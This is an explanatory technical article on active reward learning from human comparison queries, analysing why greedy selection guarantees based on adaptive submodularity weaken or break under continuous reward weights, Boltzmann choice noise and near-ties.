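# Why greedy selection guarantees break for learning rewards from human comparisons

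## What does a greedy guarantee promise, and on what conditions?

In reward learning, a branch of robotics and machine learning, a system infers what a person wants from their behaviour or answers, so nobody has to write the objective by hand. One common method is to ask comparison queries, in which the system shows a person two options (sometimes a few more), such as two ways for a car to merge into traffic, and asks which they prefer. An answer between two options carries at most one bit of information, and people will only answer so many questions, so the choice of questions matters a good deal.

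Systems that learn rewards from human comparisons usually choose their questions by greedy selection. At each step, they score the available queries by how much each would help right now and ask the best one, ignoring the questions that will come after it. Some theorems guarantee that this does nearly as well as the best possible questioning strategy, but comparisons by real people meet few of the conditions those theorems require.

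### The learning problem

Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, lay out a set-up that is standard in robotics. The options in a comparison query are trajectories, sequences of states and actions such as one complete merge. The designer chooses a list of features, numbers that summarise a trajectory (for the merging car, perhaps its average speed and its smallest distance to another vehicle). Φ(ξ) stands for the features of trajectory ξ, and the reward of the trajectory is a weighted sum of them:

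R(ξ) = w · Φ(ξ)

The reward weights w are the unknown. They represent how much each feature matters to this person, and the length of w is at most 1.

The system does not commit to a single guess at w. It keeps a belief, a probability distribution b(w) over the weights the person might have, and revises it after every answer by Bayes' rule:

b_new(w) ∝ P(answer | query, w) · b(w)

The rule raises the probability of weights that made the answer likely and lowers the probability of weights that made it unlikely. In this form, it assumes that an answer depends only on the current query and w, not on anything the person saw or said earlier.

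To apply the rule the system needs P(answer | query, w), which is a model of how people choose. A common one is the Boltzmann choice model, in which the probability of choosing an option is proportional to the exponential of its reward times a number β. For two trajectories this comes to

P(person picks ξ₁) = exp(βR(ξ₁)) / [exp(βR(ξ₁)) + exp(βR(ξ₂))] = 1 / (1 + exp(−β w · [Φ(ξ₁) − Φ(ξ₂)]))

The rationality coefficient β measures how reliably the person picks the option with the higher reward. If ξ₁ is better by one unit of reward, the person picks it 73% of the time at β = 1 and 99% of the time at β = 5. At β = 0, the person is equally likely to pick either option. As β increases, the probability of picking the better option approaches 100%. Bıyık and colleagues present the model for demonstrations, where the person in effect picks from everything the robot could do, but the same formula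 covers comparisons when there are only two options.

### Why nobody computes the best sequence of questions

Ideally the system would follow the best policy, where a policy is a rule that chooses the next question based on the answers so far. For comparison queries, a policy is a tree that branches on which option the person picks. These trees get large quickly. Each query is either unasked, answered one way, or answered the other, so with 20 queries there are 3²⁰ possible records of answers, about 3.5 billion. A policy must specify the next question for every record it can reach.

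Zhuo and Nagarajan (2025), in *A Simple Approximation Algorithm for Optimal Decision Tree*, study the problem in its simplest form. One of m hypotheses is true, every query has a known response under every hypothesis, and the aim is to find the true one at the least expected cost. Finding the best tree is NP-hard, which means that nobody has an efficient algorithm and few computer scientists expect one. Zhuo and Nagarajan cite earlier results showing that it is NP-hard even to get within a factor smaller than ln m of the best cost when the hypotheses have unequal prior probabilities, or within a factor smaller than 4 when they are all equally likely. A logarithmic factor is therefore about the best guarantee anyone can hope to prove for a practical method on the general problem. Bıyık and colleagues say they choose queries greedily because planning an adaptive sequence is computationally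 hard.

### Diminishing returns for questions

*Adaptive Submodularity* (Golovin and Krause, 2010) introduced the property that the guarantees depend on. Ordinary submodularity is diminishing returns for sets. For example, one more temperature sensor adds less to a building that already has twenty than to one that has two. The paper extended this idea to decisions that depend on what earlier decisions revealed.

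Write ψ for the record so far, meaning the questions and their answers, and S_ψ for the set of questions in it. Write f(S, w) for the value of having asked the set S of questions when the person's true weights are w. Then the expected benefit of one more question q is

Δ(q | ψ) = E[ f(S_ψ ∪ {q}, w) − f(S_ψ, w) | ψ ]

where the expectation runs over the belief that the system holds after ψ. The objective f is adaptive monotone if Δ(q | ψ) ≥ 0 for every question and every record, so that asking never hurts on average. It is adaptive submodular if

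Δ(q | ψ) ≥ Δ(q | ψ′) whenever ψ′ extends ψ and does not yet contain q.

In words, a question's expected benefit never grows as more answers come in. The inequality must hold for every record that could arise, even very unlikely ones, not just on average.

A small example from Golovin and Krause shows how a simple objective can lack the property. Take a set of items that are either all worth 1 or all worth 0, with probability one half each, and let f be the total value collected. The first item has an expected benefit of 0.5. If it turns out to be worth 1, the next item has an expected benefit of 1. Although f only adds up values, observing one item can raise the expected value of the rest. The property therefore depends on both the objective and the belief, as well as on what each step reveals. Golovin and Krause retracted a claim of their own on this point. Their viral-marketing objective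 has the property when the marketer sees the whole chain of purchases that a free sample sets off, but not when the marketer sees only the first round of contacts.

### Greedy selection with a fixed number of questions

Golovin and Krause prove that if f is adaptive monotone and adaptive submodular, greedily choosing k questions achieves an expected value at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of that of the best policy with k questions.

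Suppose the greedy rule stops at any point and the best k-question policy runs next. By monotonicity, all the questions together are worth at least as much as the best policy alone, so the k added questions must close the whole gap between the value so far and the best value. By adaptive submodularity, none of them can be worth more later in the sequence, whatever the earlier answers, than it would be worth now. The greedy rule picks the question worth most now, so that question closes at least 1/k of the gap. After k greedy questions, at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the original gap is left, which is 33% for k = 5, 35% for k = 10, and never more than 1/e, or about 37%.

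The same reasoning shows that ℓ greedy questions achieve at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/k) of what the best policy achieves with k questions. Asking twice as many questions as the best policy raises the guaranteed fraction to 86%, and asking three times as many raises it to 95%. When both ask the same number, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a better fraction than 1 − 1/e unless P = NP. This limit holds even when every outcome is known beforehand and the whole selection could be fixed in advance.

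The 63% applies only to f. Suppose f is the probability mass of wrong candidates that the questions have removed, and the best policy would remove 99.9% of the mass in ten questions. The greedy rule could then leave almost 37% of the mass in place after its ten questions and still satisfy the theorem.

Adaptive submodularity also saves computation. A question's score never rises from one round to the next, so a program can skip re-scoring any question whose old score is already below the current leader's. In two sensor-selection problems, Golovin and Krause measured speed-ups of roughly 4 to 40 times. The sum of the k largest current benefits is also an upper limit on what any policy could still gain with k more questions, and it can be used during a run to bound how much the greedy rule may be losing.

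Without the property, no comparable guarantee holds for objectives in general. Golovin and Krause construct "treasure hunting" problems, in which the states of a group of items jointly encode where a treasure lies. The items are therefore worth little individually but a great deal together. Under standard complexity assumptions, efficient algorithms can guarantee almost nothing on such problems, because none can get within a factor of n^(1−ε) of the best policy, where n is the number of items and ε is any small positive number.

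### Greedy selection until one reward is left

The other form of guarantee concerns a system that keeps asking questions until it has identified the reward exactly. Suppose there is a finite list of m candidate rewards, each with a prior probability, and the person always picks the option with the higher true reward. Each answer then permanently rules out some candidates, and those that remain form the version space.

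The natural greedy rule here asks the question that removes the most prior probability mass from the version space in expectation. Its usual name is generalized binary search, since with two possible answers it always picks the most even split. Let the remaining candidates that predict one answer have total prior mass a, and those that predict the other have mass b. The question removes b with probability a/(a + b) and removes a with probability b/(a + b), so the expected removal is

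Δ = 2ab / (a + b)

This is the harmonic mean of a and b, which rises when either rises. Answers never increase a or b, because an eliminated candidate never returns. Δ therefore never increases either, and this property is called adaptive submodularity. Golovin and Krause prove it in essentially this way for any number of possible answers.

Requiring complete identification adds a logarithmic factor to the greedy guarantee. Suppose the best policy always finishes within k questions. By the result for fixed numbers of questions, the expected shortfall from complete identification after ℓ greedy questions is below e^(−ℓ/k). Let p_min be the smallest prior probability of any candidate. If the greedy rule were still unfinished for some true reward, that reward would have probability at least p_min, and the wrong candidates still remaining would have total probability at least p_min, so the expected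 shortfall would be at least p_min². These bounds contradict each other once ℓ reaches 2k ln(1/p_min), so the greedy rule must have finished by then. Golovin and Krause's theorem on the worst-case number of questions makes this precise, giving a factor of 2 ln(1/p_min) + 1 for identification.

The bound that people usually quote is about the expected number of questions. In the form that Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010), in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations*, gave it, the expected cost of generalized binary search is at most

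(ln(1/p_min) + 1) × the expected cost of the best policy.

The multiplier, called the approximation factor, is 7.9 for 1,000 equally likely rewards. Telling 1,000 rewards apart takes at least about ten two-way answers, so if a perfect policy needed ten questions, the bound would allow the greedy rule about 79.

Nan and Saligrama pointed out in 2017 that the proof of this bound was flawed, and Golovin and Krause's revised text claims only a weaker bound with the factor squared, which is 62.5 for the same 1,000 rewards. Later work has recovered most of the difference. Esfandiari, Karbasi and Mirrokni (2019), in *Adaptivity in Adaptive Submodularity*, proved a bound with a single logarithm, from which Zhuo and Nagarajan derive a factor of 2 ln(1/p_min) for identification with questions of equal cost (13.8 in the example). Al-Thani, Cui and Nagarajan (2022), in *Minimum Cost Adaptive Submodular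 Cover*, proved that greedy cost is at most 4(1 + ln(Q/η)) times the best for a broad class of adaptive submodular objectives. Here Q is the value at which questioning stops, and every unfinished record's value is at least η below Q. With equally likely candidates, Q/η is m − 1. For equally likely candidates and two possible answers, Zhuo and Nagarajan also list a factor of ln m from earlier work, which is in line with the original claim.

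No proof can restore the original factor for every adaptive submodular objective, at least when questions differ in cost. *Lower Bound on the Greedy Approximation Ratio for Adaptive Submodular Cover* (Harris and Nagarajan, 2024) gives a counterexample with four tests, where the goal is to get one positive result. Tests a and b each depend on a separate pair of hidden bits, test c depends on one bit from each pair, and a fourth, more expensive test always succeeds. At the start a, b and c look equally good, so the greedy rule may begin with c (a small change to the costs forces it to), which leaves a and b with only one untested bit each. A better order is a, then b, then the fourth test. Here Q = 1, so a factor of 1 + ln Q would make the greedy rule optimal, but the greedy rule costs 1.15 times as much as the best policy, and a computer search found a case with a ratio of 1.3. The example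 also refutes the unequal-cost version of the squared bound. Because it is not an identification problem, it does not settle whether the original factor holds for identification problems under every prior.

We can therefore rely on the logarithmic dependence on 1/p_min, but not on the exact constant. The dependence on p_min itself comes partly from the choice of objective. For any finite list of candidates, whatever the prior and the costs, Zhuo and Nagarajan prove a factor of 8(1 + ln m) for a greedy rule that counts how many candidates a question is expected to eliminate and ignores their prior mass.

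### Three rewards and two questions

We can check the property by hand in a small case with three candidate rewards over two features and two comparison queries, A and B. The first trajectory's features minus the second's are (1, 0) in query A and (1, 1) in query B. The reward gap is the dot product of a reward's weights and this difference, and a person who answers without noise picks the first trajectory when the gap is positive.

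| Reward | Prior | Weights | Gap in question A | Gap in question B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.01 | (−0.5, 0.8) | −0.5 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.01 | (−0.5, −0.8) | −0.5 | −1.3 |

So A separates reward 1 from rewards 2 and 3, and B separates reward 3 from rewards 1 and 2. At the start, A's expected removal of version-space mass is 2 × 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0392 and B's is 2 × 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0198, so the greedy rule selects A. With probability 0.98, the answer leaves only reward 1, which ends the questioning and reduces B's expected benefit to zero. Otherwise, rewards 2 and 3 remain with mass 0.01 each, and B's expected benefit falls from 0.0198 to 0.01, because B will remove 0.01 whichever way the person answers. If B is asked first, A's expected benefit falls from 0.0392 to 0.0198 if the answer rules out reward 3, and to zero if it leaves only reward 3. Those are all the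 records that can arise, so the property holds.

The objective measures mass on the scale of the original prior, where rewards 2 and 3 together never held more than 0.02, so B's expected removal falls after A rules out reward 1. As a share of the remaining mass, however, it rises from about 2% to 50%. Most people would say B had become more useful, since it now settles which reward is correct. If an objective uses the rescaled belief, as information gain does, a question's expected gain can increase after earlier answers.

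The greedy rule needs 1.02 questions on average here, while starting with B would take 1.99. These are the only two policies worth considering, so the greedy rule is optimal. The quoted approximation factor for this prior is ln 100 + 1 = 5.6, which would allow an average of up to 5.7 questions, even though the problem has only two. Golovin and Krause expect such worst-case bounds to be quite loose in many applications, so a large approximation factor is weak evidence that greedy selection does badly.

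### The conditions

The guarantee weakens gradually when some of its conditions hold only approximately. If the system cannot find the best question but asks one with at least 1/α of the best expected benefit, the 63% becomes 1 − e^(−1/α), which is 39% for α = 2. An absolute error of at most ε at each step lowers the guaranteed benefit by at most ℓε over ℓ questions. A wrong prior also does limited harm if its error ratio is bounded. For example, a prior that is nowhere more than 20% too high or 20% too low acts like α = 1.5, which lowers the guarantee to 49%. This bound does not apply if the system gave the true reward zero probability, because no finite ratio describes that error.

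Other conditions are stricter. The argument for version-space removal holds only if candidates are removed permanently, and the expected-cost bound holds only if p_min is above zero. The value f must depend on which questions the system has asked and on the true weights, not on the order of the questions. Golovin and Krause note that their framework does not directly address problems in which a selection changes the hidden state.

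| Condition | Where the guarantee uses it | What breaks it in reward learning |
|---|---|---|
| Finitely many candidate rewards | The cost bound contains ln(1/p_min) or ln m | Reward weights vary continuously, so under a smooth belief each exact w has probability zero |
| The reward fixes every answer | Each answer removes candidates for good | Under the Boltzmann choice model with finite β, every w allows either answer |
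| An objective with adaptive submodularity | No later question can be worth more than it is worth now | Information gain lacks the property; volume removal has a bound, but in unnormalised volume, which says little about learning |
| Finitely many questions and an exact greedy step | The chosen question must be worth at least as much as any question in the best policy | Trajectories form a continuum, and a numerical search or a finite candidate pool can miss the best query |
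| A correct model of the person | The expected benefits use the true prior and the true answer probabilities | People may choose in ways that no setting of w and β describes |
| A benefit that does not depend on order | The proof runs the best policy after the greedy questions and counts its value in full | People tire, and their preferences can change during questioning |

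## What happens to the bound when reward weights are continuous?

The theorem bounds the expected number of questions at ln(1/p_min) + 1 times the best policy's expected number, where p_min is the smallest probability the belief gives to any weight vector. Reward weights are real numbers, and a smooth belief over them gives every exact vector w a probability of zero. As p_min approaches zero, ln(1/p_min) grows without limit, so the theorem gives no finite factor.

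The best policy cannot finish either. If the person answers without noise, they prefer ξ₁ to ξ₂ exactly when w · [Φ(ξ₁) − Φ(ξ₂)] > 0, so each answer reveals only which side of a plane through the origin w lies on. Any finite number of answers leaves infinitely many possible values of w. Even an endless series of questions could not recover the length of w, because w and any positive multiple of w lead to the same preferences (Biyik, Anari and Sadigh, 2024, *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*). The theorem therefore compares two infinite numbers of questions, which is no evidence for or against greedy selection.

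### Putting the weights on a grid

The usual fix is to allow each weight only a finite number of values. Four weights with 20 levels each give 20⁴ = 160,000 cells. If all cells are equally likely, the factor is ln 160,000 + 1, or about 13. Each answer gives at most one bit, so any policy needs at least log₂ 160,000 = 17.3 questions on average. The product of the two is about 224, so the greedy rule could average that many questions and still satisfy the theorem. In an experiment, Golovin and colleagues asked each of 11 people 30 questions about which of two lotteries they preferred.

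The bound varies considerably with the theorem used. The factor of ln m for equally likely candidates gives 207 questions, the factor of 2 ln(1/p_min) gives 414, and the squared factor gives about 2,900. These are upper bounds, not forecasts of how many questions the greedy rule will need. If some question always splits the remaining cells evenly, the rule finds the right cell in 17 or 18 questions.

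In general, dividing the range of each of d weights into 1/ε levels gives (1/ε)ᵈ cells and a factor of

d · ln(1/ε) + 1

*Efficient Active Learning of Halfspaces* (Gonen, Sabato and Shalev-Shwartz, 2012) derives the same growth rate for classifiers that label a point by which side of a plane through the origin it lies on. Learning from noise-free comparisons has the same geometry, with the difference between the two options' features in place of the point.

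| Weights | Levels per weight | Cells | Factor | Fewest questions on average, any policy | Questions the bound tolerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 10,000 | 10.2 | 13.3 | 136 |
| 4 | 20 | 160,000 | 13.0 | 17.3 | 224 |
| 4 | 40 | 2.56 million | 15.8 | 21.3 | 335 |
| 4 | 100 | 100 million | 19.4 | 26.6 | 516 |
| 8 | 20 | 25.6 billion | 25.0 | 34.6 | 863 |

With four weights, halving ε adds 2.8 to the factor and 4 to the minimum number of questions. The last column is the product of the factor and this minimum, so it grows roughly with the square of d · ln(1/ε).

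Halving ε also multiplies the number of cells by 16, and a program that scores questions by counting cells has to go through all of them. Gonen and colleagues doubt that there is an easy shortcut, since it is NP-hard to decide whether a version space contains even one grid point. The version space's volume can't replace the count. A line in the plane, for example, has zero area but may pass through many grid points or none.

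The main weakness of the grid is that the person's true weights almost never lie on it, however fine it is. For example, if there are two weights, the grid spacing is 0.1, and the true weights are (0.52, 0.48), the nearest grid point is (0.5, 0.5). For a query with feature difference (1, −1.05), the true reward gap is 0.016, but the gap at the nearest grid point is −0.025. A perfectly accurate answer therefore eliminates that point, and enough such questions can eliminate every point on the grid. The theorem compares the greedy rule only with the best policy for a person whose weights are on the grid. The allowance for a wrong prior does not help, because a prior on the grid gives the true weights zero probability.

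### A finite list of questions

Another repair keeps the weights continuous but limits the queries to a finite pool. Weight vectors that give the same answers to every query in the pool form one region, and there are finitely many regions. The identification theorem applies again because p_min is now the mass of the smallest region, which is above zero. The theorem then covers learning how the person would answer every query in the pool, but not learning w itself. A system that constructs new trajectories for each query has no such pool, and errors in its search for trajectories separately weaken the guarantee.

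The smallest region can be very small. Suppose the pool contains two nearly identical queries whose feature differences point 0.1° apart, and all directions of w are equally likely. The weights that imply yes to the first query and no to the second have only 1/3,600 of the probability mass, so this pair alone pushes the factor above 9. If the numbers in the pool have precision c, Gonen and colleagues show that p_min is at least (c/d)^(d²), so the factor is at most of order d² · log(d/c). For four weights and c = 0.01, the bound on ln(1/p_min) is about 96, much worse than on the grid. They also prove that some dependence on the precision is unavoidable.

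Stopping early gives a better factor. The algorithm halts before only one region is left and predicts the remaining answers by an approximate majority vote among the weights that have not been ruled out. The factor then depends on the mass of the region that contains the true weights instead of the mass of the smallest region. If every query in the pool has a reward gap of at least γ after suitable scaling, that mass is at least γᵈ, and the factor is of order d · log(1/γ). However, a large pool of robot trajectories will usually contain near-ties, which make γ small.

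Greedy selection can require many questions even when the factor is small. Gonen and colleagues describe pools of up to about 1/γᵈ queries where each query has some weight vector that gives a different answer to that query alone. If the person answers every query the same way, any policy must ask the whole pool to rule out a single exception. The greedy rule compares well here only because the best policy needs just as many queries.

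### Learning enough to act

A robot rarely needs the exact weights, because many weight vectors lead to the same best behaviour. Suppose a car can merge in three ways, and the features for speed and distance to other vehicles are (1, 0.2) for the fast merge, (0.7, 0.7) for the moderate one and (0.2, 1) for the cautious one. If both weights are positive, the fast merge is best when the weight on distance is less than 0.6 times the weight on speed, the cautious merge is best when it is more than 1.67 times the weight on speed, and the moderate merge is best in between. Two comparisons are always enough to find the best merge, whereas finding the direction of the weight vector w to the nearest degree takes at least 6.5 comparisons on average, since there are 90 candidates.

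Standard objectives do not make this distinction. *A Generalized Acquisition Function* (2024) describes both volume removal and information gain as ways to reduce uncertainty about the reward function's parameters.

Changing the goal to finding the best behaviour changes which greedy rule is safe. Golovin and colleagues give an example with n equally likely candidates, where question i separates candidate i from all the others and only candidate n requires a different decision. Question n alone determines the decision. But a rule that chooses questions by how much version-space mass they remove scores all n equally, so it may ask about n/2 of them on average before it can stop. Their alternative, EC² (equivalence class edge cutting), links every pair of candidates that require different decisions and weights each link by the product of the two prior probabilities. A link breaks when an answer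 eliminates either candidate, and EC² asks the question expected to break links with the greatest total weight.

This objective is adaptively submodular, and Golovin and colleagues state a factor of 2 ln(1/p_min) + 1. Their proof uses the general cost theorem that later needed correction, so the constant is doubtful. More importantly for continuous weights, p_min is still the probability of a single candidate, not of a whole class. In the merging example, the factor is 10 for 90 directions and 14.6 for 900, although two questions find the best merge in both cases. With continuous weights, the factor is again infinite.

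The other common replacement is a target accuracy: stop asking questions once the remaining version space is small enough. Golovin and Krause show that capping an adaptive submodular objective at a quota keeps it adaptive submodular, so the greedy rule can aim to remove, say, 99% of the mass. The bound on the number of questions then depends on the smallest amount by which an unfinished record can miss the quota, which can be arbitrarily close to zero when the weights are continuous. The result for fixed numbers of questions is simpler. If the greedy rule asks ln(1/δ) times as many questions as the best policy, its expected remaining mass is at most δ more than the best policy's. For δ = 1%, that means 4.6 times as many questions, however many candidates there are.

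A small remaining mass δ does not guarantee an accurate estimate of w. A ball of radius ε has a share εᵈ of the unit ball's volume, so locating w within such a ball under a uniform belief requires δ to be about εᵈ, and ln(1/δ) becomes d · ln(1/ε). With four weights and ε = 0.05, this is 12, as it was on the grid. Even then, the remaining region may be long and thin, with very different weights at its two ends. Some analyses of continuous weights, including *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026), count the answers that a greedy rule needs instead of comparing it with a best policy.

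### The 63% guarantee survives on paper

The 1 − 1/e guarantee for a fixed number of questions does not contain p_min. *Near-optimal Active Reconstruction* (2025) traces the guarantee to the proof step showing that each greedy choice closes a fixed share of the remaining gap. This step depends on the number of questions, not the number of candidates. Golovin and Krause state the theorem for a finite set of questions with finitely many possible answers, and a continuous belief over w gives each pattern of answers a probability, just as a discrete one does.

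The guarantee holds for continuous weights if the objective is adaptive monotone and adaptive submodular. Version-space mass meets this condition when answers are noise-free. But the guarantee applies only to the mass removed, not to the mass that remains.

Mussmann (2026), in *The Approximation Ratio for the Risk of Myopic Bayesian Active Learning*, makes the same criticism of guarantees for linear regression, where the answers are numbers rather than choices. In a simulation with 20 weights and 1,000 possible observations, an existing bound of this kind became vacuous after about ten observations. Mussmann instead proves a bound on the remaining error, but the proof requires that the remaining uncertainty depend on which observations the system makes and not on their values. This condition holds for linear regression but not for comparisons.

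### Representing the belief by samples

After a few answers, the continuous belief has no convenient formula, so most systems store it as a list of M sampled weight vectors rather than on a grid. They draw the samples by Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that use a random walk. In the Metropolis version, the program starts at some w and proposes a random step. If the belief is denser at the new point, the program moves there. If not, it moves with probability equal to the ratio of the new density to the current one, and otherwise stays put. The program uses only this ratio, so it never has to compute the constant that makes the belief sum to one. In the long run, the walk visits each region in proportion to its mass.

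This works best when the belief is log-concave, meaning the logarithm of its density is concave, because the density then has no separate peaks for the walk to get stuck on. A uniform prior over the unit ball is log-concave, and multiplying it by the two-option Boltzmann formula for each answer keeps the belief log-concave. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, used a log-concave distribution over continuous weights. According to *Sampling and Integration of Logconcave Functions* (2024), Applegate and Kannan gave the first sampling method for general log-concave functions whose running time grows polynomially with the number of dimensions. But computing the exact volume of a version space is intractable, and Gonen and colleagues also estimate it by random sampling.

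To speed up sampling, Biyik and colleagues' 2024 paper replaces the Boltzmann probability of an answer with min(1, exp(g)), where g is the reward of the chosen option minus that of the other. The replacement is close to the original when the person picks a much worse option, but at an exact tie it gives 1 instead of 0.5. Each answer can therefore distort the relative weight of two vectors by up to a factor of two, and in the worst case these distortions multiply across answers.

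The system then estimates a query's score by averaging over the samples. The estimate is good for queries that split the belief fairly evenly. With 1,000 independent samples, the estimated share on one side of an even split has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, and mistaking a 45–55 split for an even one loses only 1% of the expected removal. The estimate is less reliable for small regions. A region with 0.1% of the mass has a 37% chance of containing none of the 1,000 samples, and in practice the chance is higher because successive steps of a random walk are similar.

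If the greedy rule uses the samples only to estimate each question's benefit under the full belief, it is still guaranteed at least 63% of the benefit of the best policy for continuous weights, minus the accumulated estimation error.

Applying the identification bound to the M samples as if they were the complete list of candidates makes p_min equal to 1/M, so the factor is 7.9 for 1,000 samples but only 3.3 for 10. Using fewer samples improves the guarantee but describes the belief less accurately. With 10 samples, the guarantee only covers telling ten vectors apart, and the true weights are almost certainly not one of them. Ten answers that each split the candidates evenly are enough to single out one of 1,000 samples. On the continuum, the same ten answers leave about a thousandth of the volume, and in four dimensions a ball of that size still has a radius of 0.18, compared with 1 for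 the whole space.

The list of candidates also changes between queries. After ten even splits, hardly any of the original 1,000 samples would fit the answers, so Biyik and colleagues describe running the sampler again for every query. Resampling adds new candidates each time, but the identification proof requires a single list from which answers only remove candidates.

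## What does Boltzmann choice noise do to the bound?

The identification theorem does not apply when the person answers according to the Boltzmann choice model, even with a finite list of comparison queries and a finite list of candidate rewards, which keeps p_min above zero. Its proof assumes that the true reward determines every answer. With noise, the version space stops shrinking, repeating a question becomes useful, and the error rate can come arbitrarily close to one half.

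### No answer rules anything out

Under the Boltzmann choice model with finite β, every candidate reward gives both answers nonzero probability, so no answer eliminates a candidate. The expected removal of version-space mass is zero for every query, and a greedy rule that maximises it has no basis for choosing one. Even the best policy can't narrow the candidates to one, so the theorem again compares two infinite numbers of questions.

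Noisy answers still shift the belief. Suppose two rewards are equally likely, β = 1, and ξ₁ is better than ξ₂ by one unit under the first reward and worse by one unit under the second. If the person picks ξ₁, the odds in favour of the first reward rise by a factor of 0.731/0.269 = 2.7, which raises its probability from 50% to 73%. If they then pick ξ₂, it returns to 50%. To reach 99%, one option must be chosen five more times than the other, which takes about 11 answers on average, compared with one answer without noise.

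### Asking the same question twice

The theorem's objective f(S, w) depends on the set S of questions asked, so repeating a question already in S adds nothing. This is right for a person who always gives the same answer, but under the Boltzmann choice model a second answer is a new random draw and adds evidence. Repetition can even reveal the size of the reward gap as well as its sign, which noise-free answers cannot. For example, a person who picks ξ₁ 73% of the time has a reward gap of 1/β, and one who picks it 99% of the time has a gap of 4.6/β.

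This kind of noise is repeatable, or non-persistent. Under persistent noise, a person who makes a mistake would make the same mistake every time. Chen, Hassani and Krause (2016), in *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests*, accept repeatable noise as a model of measurement error, but note that in many applications a repeated test is impossible or gives an identical result.

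Comparison queries probably fall in between, since a person who sees the same two merges again may remember their first answer. The Boltzmann update would still count each repeat as new evidence. In the example above, five identical answers would raise the odds to 148 to 1, even if the last four only repeated the first.

*Optimal Decision Tree and Adaptive Submodular Ranking with Noisy Outcomes* (Jia, Navidi and colleagues, 2023) explains that persistent noise is more general than repeatable noise. A theorem about persistent noise also covers repeatable noise if the list contains enough copies of each question, each with its own noise. The reverse does not hold, because repeating a question does not remove a persistent error.

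### Near-ties

If noise is repeatable, the obvious remedy is to ask each question R times and take the majority answer. Suppose generalized binary search needs n₀ questions when there is no noise. *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (2009) proves that the majority version then finds the right candidate in R · n₀ questions with probability at least

1 − n₀ · exp(−R(½ − α)²)

where α is the error rate. Under the Boltzmann choice model, α = 1/(1 + exp(β × gap)), which approaches one half as the reward gap approaches zero. The last column of the table shows how many repeats this bound requires for a search of ten questions to succeed with probability 95%, if every question has the same gap.

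| β × reward gap | Error rate | Most information one answer can carry (bits) | Repeats per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.7% | 0.72 | 26 |
| 1 | 27% | 0.16 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 38% | 0.044 | 354 |
| 0.1 | 47.5% | 0.0018 | about 8,500 |

Fewer repeats may be enough in practice, but majority voting is not to blame for the steep growth. *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023) proves that a binary search with noisy comparisons needs at least about log n divided by the information per answer, where n is the number of possible positions. A system must identify near-ties to avoid them, but which queries are near-ties depends on the weights it is learning.

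Several proofs exclude near-ties by assumption. *A Tight Analysis of Greedy Yields Subexponential Time Approximation* (2019) describes a method by Kääriäinen that turns a noise-free questioning tree that asks C questions on average into a noisy one that asks O(C log C log log C). The method requires every error rate to stay below ½ − ε for some fixed ε > 0. A finite pool with no exact ties always has such an ε, but one near-tie can make it tiny, and the number of repeats needed grows roughly as 1/ε².

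Gan, Jia and Li (2021), in *Greedy Approximation Algorithms for Active Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, also allow repeats, and they compare their greedy rule with the best policy that faces the same noise. With m candidates and a permitted error probability of δ, their factor is of order

(1/s) · log(m/δ) · log m

This factor does not depend on the number of questions, which is an advantage when the pool is large. The difficulty is s, the smallest nonzero Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) between the answers that two candidate rewards predict for the same question. If one reward predicts that the person picks ξ₁ 50% of the time and another predicts 52%, s is at most 0.0008 and 1/s is at least about 1,250. Under the Boltzmann choice model, most pairs of rewards differ at least slightly on most questions, so a single question with two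 nearly identical trajectories can make the factor useless for the whole pool. Gan and colleagues describe a modification of their algorithms for small s. They also say that adaptive submodularity does not hold in their setting, so their proof uses a different argument.

### Turning noise into extra hypotheses

In 2010, Golovin and colleagues instead kept the noise-free theory and enlarged the list of hypotheses so that the problem no longer contained noise.

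In their introductory example, a person answers exactly one of N questions wrongly, and each question is equally likely to be that one. The system makes N copies of each reward. Copy i gives the reward's own answers except that answer i is reversed, and it receives 1/N of the reward's prior probability. Each copy determines every answer, so an answer can again eliminate hypotheses permanently. Any two rewards must differ on at least three questions, because if they differed on only two, reversing one answer in each could make their answers identical. The system only needs to identify which reward the true copy came from, so the copies of one reward form a group.

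The general version works as follows:

1. A noise pattern θ settles in advance how the noise affects each of the N answers.
2. Each pair of a reward w and a noise pattern θ becomes one hypothesis, with prior probability P(w, θ). The pair determines all N answers.
3. For each complete record of N answers, the system works out which decision would have the lowest expected loss.
4. All pairs that lead to the same decision form one group, and the system asks questions until only one group remains.

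Step 3 is necessary because independent errors can produce any record under any reward. Several rewards may therefore remain possible even after all N answers, so the system aims for the decision it would make if it had them all. Each question has one fixed answer in the record, so the noise is persistent.

The greedy rule for step 4 is EC², which cuts links between hypotheses in different groups. Golovin and colleagues state that its expected cost is at most

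(2 ln(1/p′_min) + 1) × the expected cost of the best policy with the same aim

where p′_min is the smallest positive probability of any pair (w, θ).

### What the factor comes to

Suppose there are 100 equally likely rewards and 50 questions, and the person answers each question wrongly with probability 10%, independently of the others. The least likely pair combines one reward (probability 1/100) with 50 wrong answers (probability 0.1⁵⁰), so p′_min is 10⁻⁵² and the factor is about 240. A system that asks all 50 questions always reaches the required decision, and any policy that has to ask anything asks at least one question, so asking all 50 in any order is already within a factor of 50 of the best policy, and the bound of 240 adds no information.

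With finite β, the Boltzmann choice model makes every record of N two-way answers possible. There are then at least 2ᴺ pairs, so the least likely pair has probability at most 2⁻ᴺ and the factor is at least 1.39N + 1. Because this is always more than N, the theorem never improves on asking the whole list when every question counts equally.

The factor also grows as the person becomes more reliable, when it should shrink. It is 80 for a person who answers at random, 471 at an error rate of 1%, and 701 at 0.1%, because a more reliable person is less likely to make 50 mistakes in a row. At an error rate of exactly zero, the 50 wrong answers become impossible and the factor falls to 10.

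Under the corrected theorem of Al-Thani and colleagues, the factor is four times as large (about 960 at an error rate of 10%), because Q is at most 1 and η is at least p′_min² for EC².

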